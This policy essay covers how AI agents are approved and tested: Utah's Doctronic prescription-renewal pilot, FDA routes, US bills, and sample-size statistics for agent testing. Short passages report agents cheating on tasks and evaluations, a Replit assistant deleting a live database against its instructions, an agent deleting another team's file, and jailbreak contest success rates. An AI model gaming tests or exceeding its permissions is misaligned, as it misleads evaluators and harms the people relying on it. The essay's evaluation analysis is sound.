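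The change is a big improvement. The list has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients come to an average of 1.3 per drug. The AI could have started renewing some drugs on its own before a doctor had checked a single case involving them. The drug list uses at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If each class is a group, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two. A rarely used drug could still advance because doctors had reviewed more common drugs in its group. Aspirin, for example, is in the same class as the blood thinner rivaroxaban.

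Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The state does not list a move to sampling among its changes to the agreement, so the stricter rule presumably still applies.

The agreement's main weakness is that it lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what results would be good enough. One measure is the share of requests the AI approves, so an agent that approved every request would score 100%.

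Utah set numerical targets in later agreements. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce published the agreement rates the AI has to reach. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI diagnoses acne and writes the first prescription, on terms the company described in October 2026.

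| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | 250 prescriptions per medication group | 250 requests | 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Doctors review afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95%, with no serious adverse events |

Nolla has the lower target although its AI starts new treatments. That is defensible because the AI may prescribe only topical acne medicines, while a lapse or mistake in psychiatric treatment can be dangerous.

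### Results from the first five months

The state published results in May 2026, from a sample that Fierce Healthcare described as small. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI did not recommend renewal, physicians agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought it too cautious.

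For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Did not recommend renewal | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Did not recommend renewal | Physician thought it too cautious | 87 |

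In phase one, a doctor can stop the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted. In phase three, a 10% sample would include about two of them, and the review would come after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. At the same rate, 20,000 requests would include about 440 such renewals. Not all of them would be harmful, since the physicians had asked for more information about the original 22 and might have approved many after getting it.

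The 97% agreement rate is biased in the AI's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. That review could raise the rate but never lower it. A second review of a random sample of all cases, by a physician who did not know the AI's or the first physician's decisions, could have raised or lowered the rate.

In its slides *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the medical board that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published figures cannot establish this, because they show how often two physicians disagreed with each other only for cases that were already contested. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the target the state later set for Legion.

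Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient did not mention a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the physician could both approve the drug and count as agreeing. Measuring this kind of error would require independent physicians to decide a sample of cases using the patients' full medical records. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could include such a test.

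About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case of disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

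A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety when doctors are still checking every renewal. Patients may also fail to connect a later illness with the renewal. Doctronic could call every patient after 30 days and ask about side effects, hospital visits and whether they were still taking the drug.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because the system had often been too cautious. That would reduce unnecessary referrals, but it could also let through more renewals that doctors would stop. After such a change, the results from the first five months would no longer describe the system in use. The agreement anticipates regular updates but does not require Doctronic to repeat phase one after a material change, whereas European trading firms must retest an algorithm when they change it.

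### The medical board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board advises the state on licensing doctors, and it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued in its letter that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient's dose may need changing or a new drug may interact with the old one. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

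The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. On May 21, the members present at a public meeting unanimously ratified the letter, according to the Utah Medical Board (2026).

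The state had a good case for continuing phase one, because doctors were still checking every renewal and stopping would have ended the data collection. But that argument does not support phase two, in which the prescription reaches the pharmacy before a doctor sees it. To justify phase two, the state needs evidence that the AI catches the problems a doctor would catch.

The board's complaint about consultation was stronger. Doctronic's proposal had described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, and had promised to share the results with the board. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards later raised concerns about particular drugs, and the state acted on several of those concerns. If the state had consulted both boards in 2025, it could have dealt with these drugs before the first renewal.

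The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) recommended removing flecainide. It also recommended that the AI ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill, and that a physician see them after about 90 days and twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it recommended having a recent blood test on file. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

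In its memorandum, the office also considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not laboratory results, diagnoses or a doctor's reason for stopping a drug. The office decided against a strict requirement. It argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew drugs without a full record, and that some of the people who most need the service would lose it, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth visit, and note why any patient declined both.

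The office's argument that records would add little is inconsistent with other parts of the same memorandum. The office reasoned that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the memorandum requires laboratory results for blood thinners and chlorthalidone, and cites metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of a drug for which kidney tests matter. A better rule would require a record or a recent test for each drug whose safety depends on one, and leave the rest of the list open to everyone.

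### Who is responsible for a wrong renewal

Before the May memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. It now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either insure themselves or set money aside. The terms were public, so the state could have found the clause before signing the agreement.

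A licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, and the office says that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But in the signed agreement, the division promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, if the physician did not deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the physician has less reason to check the AI's work than a doctor who could lose a license over it. An approver who counts a named professional as a safeguard should ask what that person must do and what happens if they don't.

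### Where the Utah pilots stand now

Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the office says any continuation would need a new decision. Pavelle has said the company hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. These drugs would need their own test because the current results do not cover them.

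Utah has also changed how it reviews proposals. The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office. New proposals, of which the state's slides mention about 40, will go to outside evaluators for clinical and technical checks. In its original announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients took their medicines more reliably and what the program cost. For that, the state will need a comparison group, such as similar patients who renew through their usual clinic.

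### Medical agents at the FDA

Other medical agents go through the FDA, which cleared UpDoc (K253281) through the 510(k) route in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model that works under a protocol set by a physician. This makes testing easier, because a hospital can check the protocol as it would any written medical instruction and concentrate its tests of the model on whether it understands patients and stays within the protocol. As with any 510(k) device, the hospital should also look at the predicate, the earlier device to which UpDoc was compared for clearance. If the predicate had no language model, its record is not evidence of how well UpDoc handles a conversation.

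In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. It proposes rating products on two dimensions of risk, using a grid, and testing their competency in stages. It also expresses doubt that testing a product on representative inputs is enough. The paper imposes no duties on makers, but this doubt matters for anyone approving an agent.

An eye-screening system receives photographs of retinas, so a few hundred patients can represent most of the images it will receive. But a patient talking to an agent can describe the same symptom in many ways. Someone taking a blood thinner might mention black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, while asking when the pharmacy closes. An agent could handle 500 typical requests correctly and still miss that remark. Testers therefore need to write difficult cases and report the results separately from those for ordinary cases.

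Utah is considering a similar staged approach. One version in its slides resembles a doctor's career. The FDA evaluates the training, the state monitors a "digital residency," and the licensing division handles enforcement afterwards. The comparison is limited because an update can change an agent's behavior overnight, while a resident who learns to recognize internal bleeding will probably still recognize it next year.

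The FDA's TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, lets makers of selected digital health devices provide some evidence after the devices are on the market. The agency can choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while the makers collect and report data from real patients. The pilot is linked to a Medicare program that pays for results in treating chronic conditions.

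TEMPO requires the maker to collect data from the start, which is better than the case of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals used for years before outsiders measured its accuracy. But data from users alone can mislead, because people often sign up for help when their blood pressure is unusually high, and it tends to fall somewhat even without treatment. Makers should compare their patients with similar people who are not using the device, and agree with the FDA beforehand on what result would end sales of the device.

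### Who approves a general-purpose agent

Doctronic's agent has one task, but a general-purpose agent can do many, such as writing software and handling customers' refunds. In the United States, no regulator has to approve a general-purpose agent before release. The developer decides whether to release it, and each organization that uses it decides what it is allowed to do.

OpenAI described its procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular step.

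A safety case is more useful than a list of test scores because a reviewer can look for the claim the argument depends on and ask how the company tested it. But the company that writes the case also wants to release the model. When Knight Capital's staff reviewed their own trading controls, they confirmed that the existing controls worked but didn't notice which ones were missing. An outside reviewer should ask what result would have stopped the release and who had the authority to stop it.

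OpenAI also reports that a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the rate Knight lost money, a halt after 35 seconds would have limited the loss to about $6 million. But the 35 seconds begin when the order is given, so the figure is reassuring only if someone notices the problem quickly.

An organization that uses an agent still needs to test it, even if the developer has provided a safety case. The developer does not know which databases a bank will connect to the agent, how large a refund the agent may grant or how carefully staff will check its work. M-25-21 already requires US agencies to test high-impact AI before use, and this applies to agents in the same way as to older software.

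Financial regulators also put the duty on the firm. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, suggests that firms consider how to monitor which systems and data an agent can reach, where a person should oversee it, how to record its actions and how to restrict them. These suggestions are sensible, but they don't address how often the agent may be wrong, so a firm could log every action of an agent that gives bad advice to one customer in 20.

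NIST, whose face recognition tests let buyers compare products, began an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026. Part of the work concerns identity and authorization, meaning how to identify which agent is acting and on whose behalf. Such standards would help a bank block an agent that exceeds its permissions, but would not show whether the agent makes good decisions within those permissions.

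### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would give the US government a role before the release of the most capable models. None was law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what evidence they would demand and who would supply it:

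| Proposal | Evidence | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards to meet | Evaluations under the new regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Enough to win approval before the release of an advanced model | The developer, which would need the approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Findings from inside AI companies | Government evaluators placed there |

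Like Utah's agreement with Doctronic, the FRONTIER Act does not set a standard in advance, so a developer and a regulator can look at the same result and disagree about whether it is good enough. The regulator could still block a model it considered dangerous, but it would have to defend that judgment case by case.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's approach to high-risk devices. Because the developer could not release the model without approval, the regulator could require tests that the developer would not otherwise run. Review would delay releases, and the regulator would need enough experts to review models that change every few months.

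The SAFE AI Act would deal best with selective reporting, since government evaluators inside a company could see failed tests as well as successful ones. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and could let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

All three proposals concern the model, whereas Utah examined one use of a system. A regulator could find that a model is unlikely to help with a cyberattack without learning anything about whether it can renew a prescription for a blood thinner, so a hospital would still have to test that itself.

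## Calculating how much testing an AI agent would need

An organization that tests an agent itself has to decide how many cases to use. The number depends mainly on how rare serious errors must be, and it is large when they must be rare. The usual calculation assumes that test cases are independent and resemble real ones, but neither assumption is reliable for agents.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

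(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, fewer than one in 20 tests of n trials would finish without a failure, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications. The rule works for samples above about 30.

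One error in the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, the error rate at which the test would produce one error or none only 5% of the time. StatsDirect's *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval* describes the general method for any number of errors.

| Cases tested | Upper limit with no errors | Upper limit with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

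Utah's first 250 cases could at best rule out error rates above about 1.2%. Showing that errors occur in fewer than 1 case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no errors, or about 47,400 cases with one error.

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* calculates that it takes 299 cases without an error to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and that 100 such cases give only 63% confidence.

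*Bellman Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to agents, points out that the tester has to choose the number of cases in advance. A tester who starts again after every error will eventually get 299 clean cases in a row from any agent that sometimes succeeds. If the agent fails 1% of the time, this takes about 1,900 cases on average.

A good agent can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted 1 in 10,000, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without an error. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 95% of the time and succeeds in 97 of 100 runs. The confidence interval is roughly 91% to 99%, which includes 95%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 970 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval starts just above 95% and the agent passes.

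### What reviewers find in a 10% sample

Some approvers accept a small test because staff will check a sample of cases after launch. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases and staff review a random 10%. In 10,000 cases, the agent makes ten serious errors on average. Staff review 1,000 of those cases, so on average they find one error and miss nine, even if they recognize every error they see.

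Reviewers would find no serious errors in about 37% of such batches. They would have to wait for about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and by then the agent would have made about 30. If reviewers recognize only half the serious errors they review, all these waits double.

When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. NIST gives a similar warning about its search for cheating in records of AI tests. Its review tool can miss cases, so its counts include only the cheating the tool detected and don't measure how often models cheat.

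### Errors that repeat across similar cases

If an agent misreads one of an employer's payslips, it may misread all of them, whereas a caseworker who makes the same mistake will probably read the next one correctly.

This matters when testers stretch a small set of cases. Suppose a tester takes 300 real cases and writes 100 reworded versions of each, making 30,000 tests. If the agent always treats the versions of a case alike, there are really only 300 independent cases, and a clean result rules out error rates above 1%, not 0.01%. If results are only partly alike, with a correlation of r between versions, the tests are worth about

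30,000 / (1 + 99r)

independent cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces them to about 2,750. A test without errors provides no data for estimating r, so the cautious choice is to count only the distinct cases.

Rewording is still useful for finding weaknesses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing an agent's normal success rate with its rate when testers reword the instructions, change the format of the data or make a tool fail. The researchers also run each task several times to measure consistency. Two agents could each succeed 90% of the time, but one might always fail on the same tenth of tasks while the other has a 10% chance of failing any given task. The agency can send the first agent's problem tasks to staff, but it can't predict which tasks the second will fail. On the paper's consistency scale, the first scores 1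 and the second 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model needs less testing.

### Tasks with many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without error only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get about 99.98% of steps right, which is roughly one error in 5,000 steps.

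If the agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the 61% success rate rises to about 95%. Step accuracy alone therefore does not predict how often tasks fail, so testers should apply the rule of three to whole tasks. If an agent completes 1,000 tasks of 50 steps each without a failure, that counts as 1,000 cases, not 50,000.

Testers should also examine how the agent reached its result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends this because an agent's reliability depends on what it does during the whole task, not just on the outcome. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, which a tester who checked only the free space would have recorded as a success.

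### New kinds of cases and deliberate deception

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that an organization's existing test cases often do not match the mix of cases it will meet in use. Suppose a system makes no errors on 3,000 test cases, only 30 of which involve self-employed people. The upper limit on its error rate is 0.1% overall but about 10% for the self-employed. If they later make up a tenth of all cases, the overall error rate could be about 1%, ten times the limit suggested by the test.

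*Bellman Language Models* uses the same rule to estimate how often an agent will face a new kind of decision. If 150 conversations in a row contain none, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one. The count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes.

The rule gives no protection against people who try to mislead the agent, because they choose the inputs most likely to work. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to make models break their rules and succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The rate for the most resistant model was 0.3%, at which 1,000 attempts would give about the same chance. These figures do not apply to a benefits office,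 but a claimant who finds a working trick can share it with others.

### Cheating and model updates

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so a buyer can't infer much about a particular model from its developer. The margins of error are also wide. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

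Cheating can also invalidate the approver's own test. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all its capability evaluations, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it only exploited a flaw in the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 runs of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. Adding a sentence to an agent's instructions can therefore be as material a change as replacing its model.

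Changing an agent makes its earlier results less reliable. An agent that changes every three months and handles 5,000 real cases a month handles at most 15,000 on each version, which is half the number needed to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

Testers can save work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and investigating only those where the decisions differ. If the decisions match in 3,000 independent cases, they probably differ in fewer than 0.1% of similar cases. An agency with short records should be more careful. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a method for certifying changes that replaces rates estimated from past logs with cautious upper limits, and rules out certification if those limits leave no usable standard for the test.

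### Ways to reduce the burden

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets some targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation standard of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. If an error would be that serious, the approver has to make it impossible or limit the damage.

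| Measure | How it helps | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The agent cannot take the most harmful actions | That it uses its remaining permissions well |
| Reversible actions | A higher error rate is tolerable | That someone notices the error in time |
| Simulation | Thousands of cases, including rare ones, cost little | That real people and records behave like the simulated ones |
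| Parallel running without effect | The agent handles real cases while staff make the decisions | How people respond once the agent acts |
| Staged limits | A cap on daily cases limits the harm, as position limits do in trading | That errors too rare or slow to appear at one stage will not appear at the next |

Permissions work only if software outside the agent enforces them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. The assistant could not have done this if its account had lacked permission to delete the database.

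Reversibility also depends on the person affected. An agency can repay a month's missed benefit, but it can't undo an eviction.

### A test plan for benefit renewals

A hypothetical agency handles 10,000 benefit renewals a month, and its caseworkers stop the benefit in about 5% of them. The agency wants an AI agent to read each form, check wage records, ask the claimant about anything unclear and decide whether to continue or stop the benefit. It defines a serious error as stopping a benefit the claimant is still entitled to, and wants to show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 renewals. Because only about 50 in 1,000 renewals end in a stop, an agent that met this target could still be wrong in almost 1 in 50 stops.

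Under this definition, testing takes much less work. Serious errors can occur only where the agent proposes a stop, so reviewers need to investigate those proposals from scratch rather than every file.

| Stage | Cases | What reviewers investigate | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed cases | 4,750 random renewals from last year, one per household | About 240 proposed stops | At most 1 is wrong |
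| 2. Difficult cases and attacks | 60 invented cases in each of 20 groups, and ten people paid to mislead the agent for two weeks | All 1,200 decisions and every attack | No serious errors, and no attack that affects another person's claim |
| 3. Parallel running | 10,000 live renewals in one month, with no effect on claimants | About 500 proposed stops | At most 4 are wrong |
| 4. Limited use | 30,000 live renewals in about four months, in which the agent can continue benefits but not stop them | About 1,500 proposed stops and 600 random continued benefits | At most 20 proposed stops are wrong |

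Stages 1, 3 and 4 allow the largest number of errors that still rules out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Stage 1 could use 3,000 cases with no errors allowed, but an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have only a 74% chance of passing. With 4,750 cases and one error allowed, its chance would be 92%. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000 would fail this larger test about two times in three, so the agency should treat two or three errors as inconclusive and plan an even larger test.

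The test copy of the files must not contain last year's decisions, or the agent could look them up. The groups in stage 2 cover situations such as irregular pay, shared custody and a recent hospital stay. Sixty cases without an error rule out only error rates above about 5% in a group, so this stage can reveal a serious weakness but can't show that the agent meets the safety target for that group.

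In stage 3, reviewers also investigate the stops that caseworkers made that month, so that the agency can tell whether four wrong stops are better or worse than its present service. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a drug safety study, added a comparison group for a similar reason. About 16 liver problems were expected among its 1,250 patients, so a target of zero would have been unrealistic.

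Stage 4 is the first test of how claimants answer the agent's questions. Software limits the agent to 100 decisions a day in the first month and 500 after that. Caseworkers review the cases where the agent proposed stopping benefits together with the 600 where it continued them, without labels showing which is which, so they can't just confirm its proposals. Reviewing the 600 cases also shows how often the agent pays people who no longer qualify.

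If the model, its instructions or its data sources change, the agency repeats the first three stages with newly drawn and newly written cases. If several errors have the same cause, the agency fixes it and starts the stage again with new cases, even if the total number of errors is within the limit.

The agency should always have a caseworker decide whether to stop someone's benefits, even after stage 4. Letting the agent make these decisions alone would save about 250 hours a month at half an hour per case, which is less than two full-time jobs. At the maximum permitted error rate, about ten people a month would wrongly lose their benefits. A random review of 10% of all decisions would require 1,000 reviews and find about one of those errors. Having caseworkers decide all 500 proposed stops takes half as many reviews and gives them a chance to prevent all ten errors before any payment ends.
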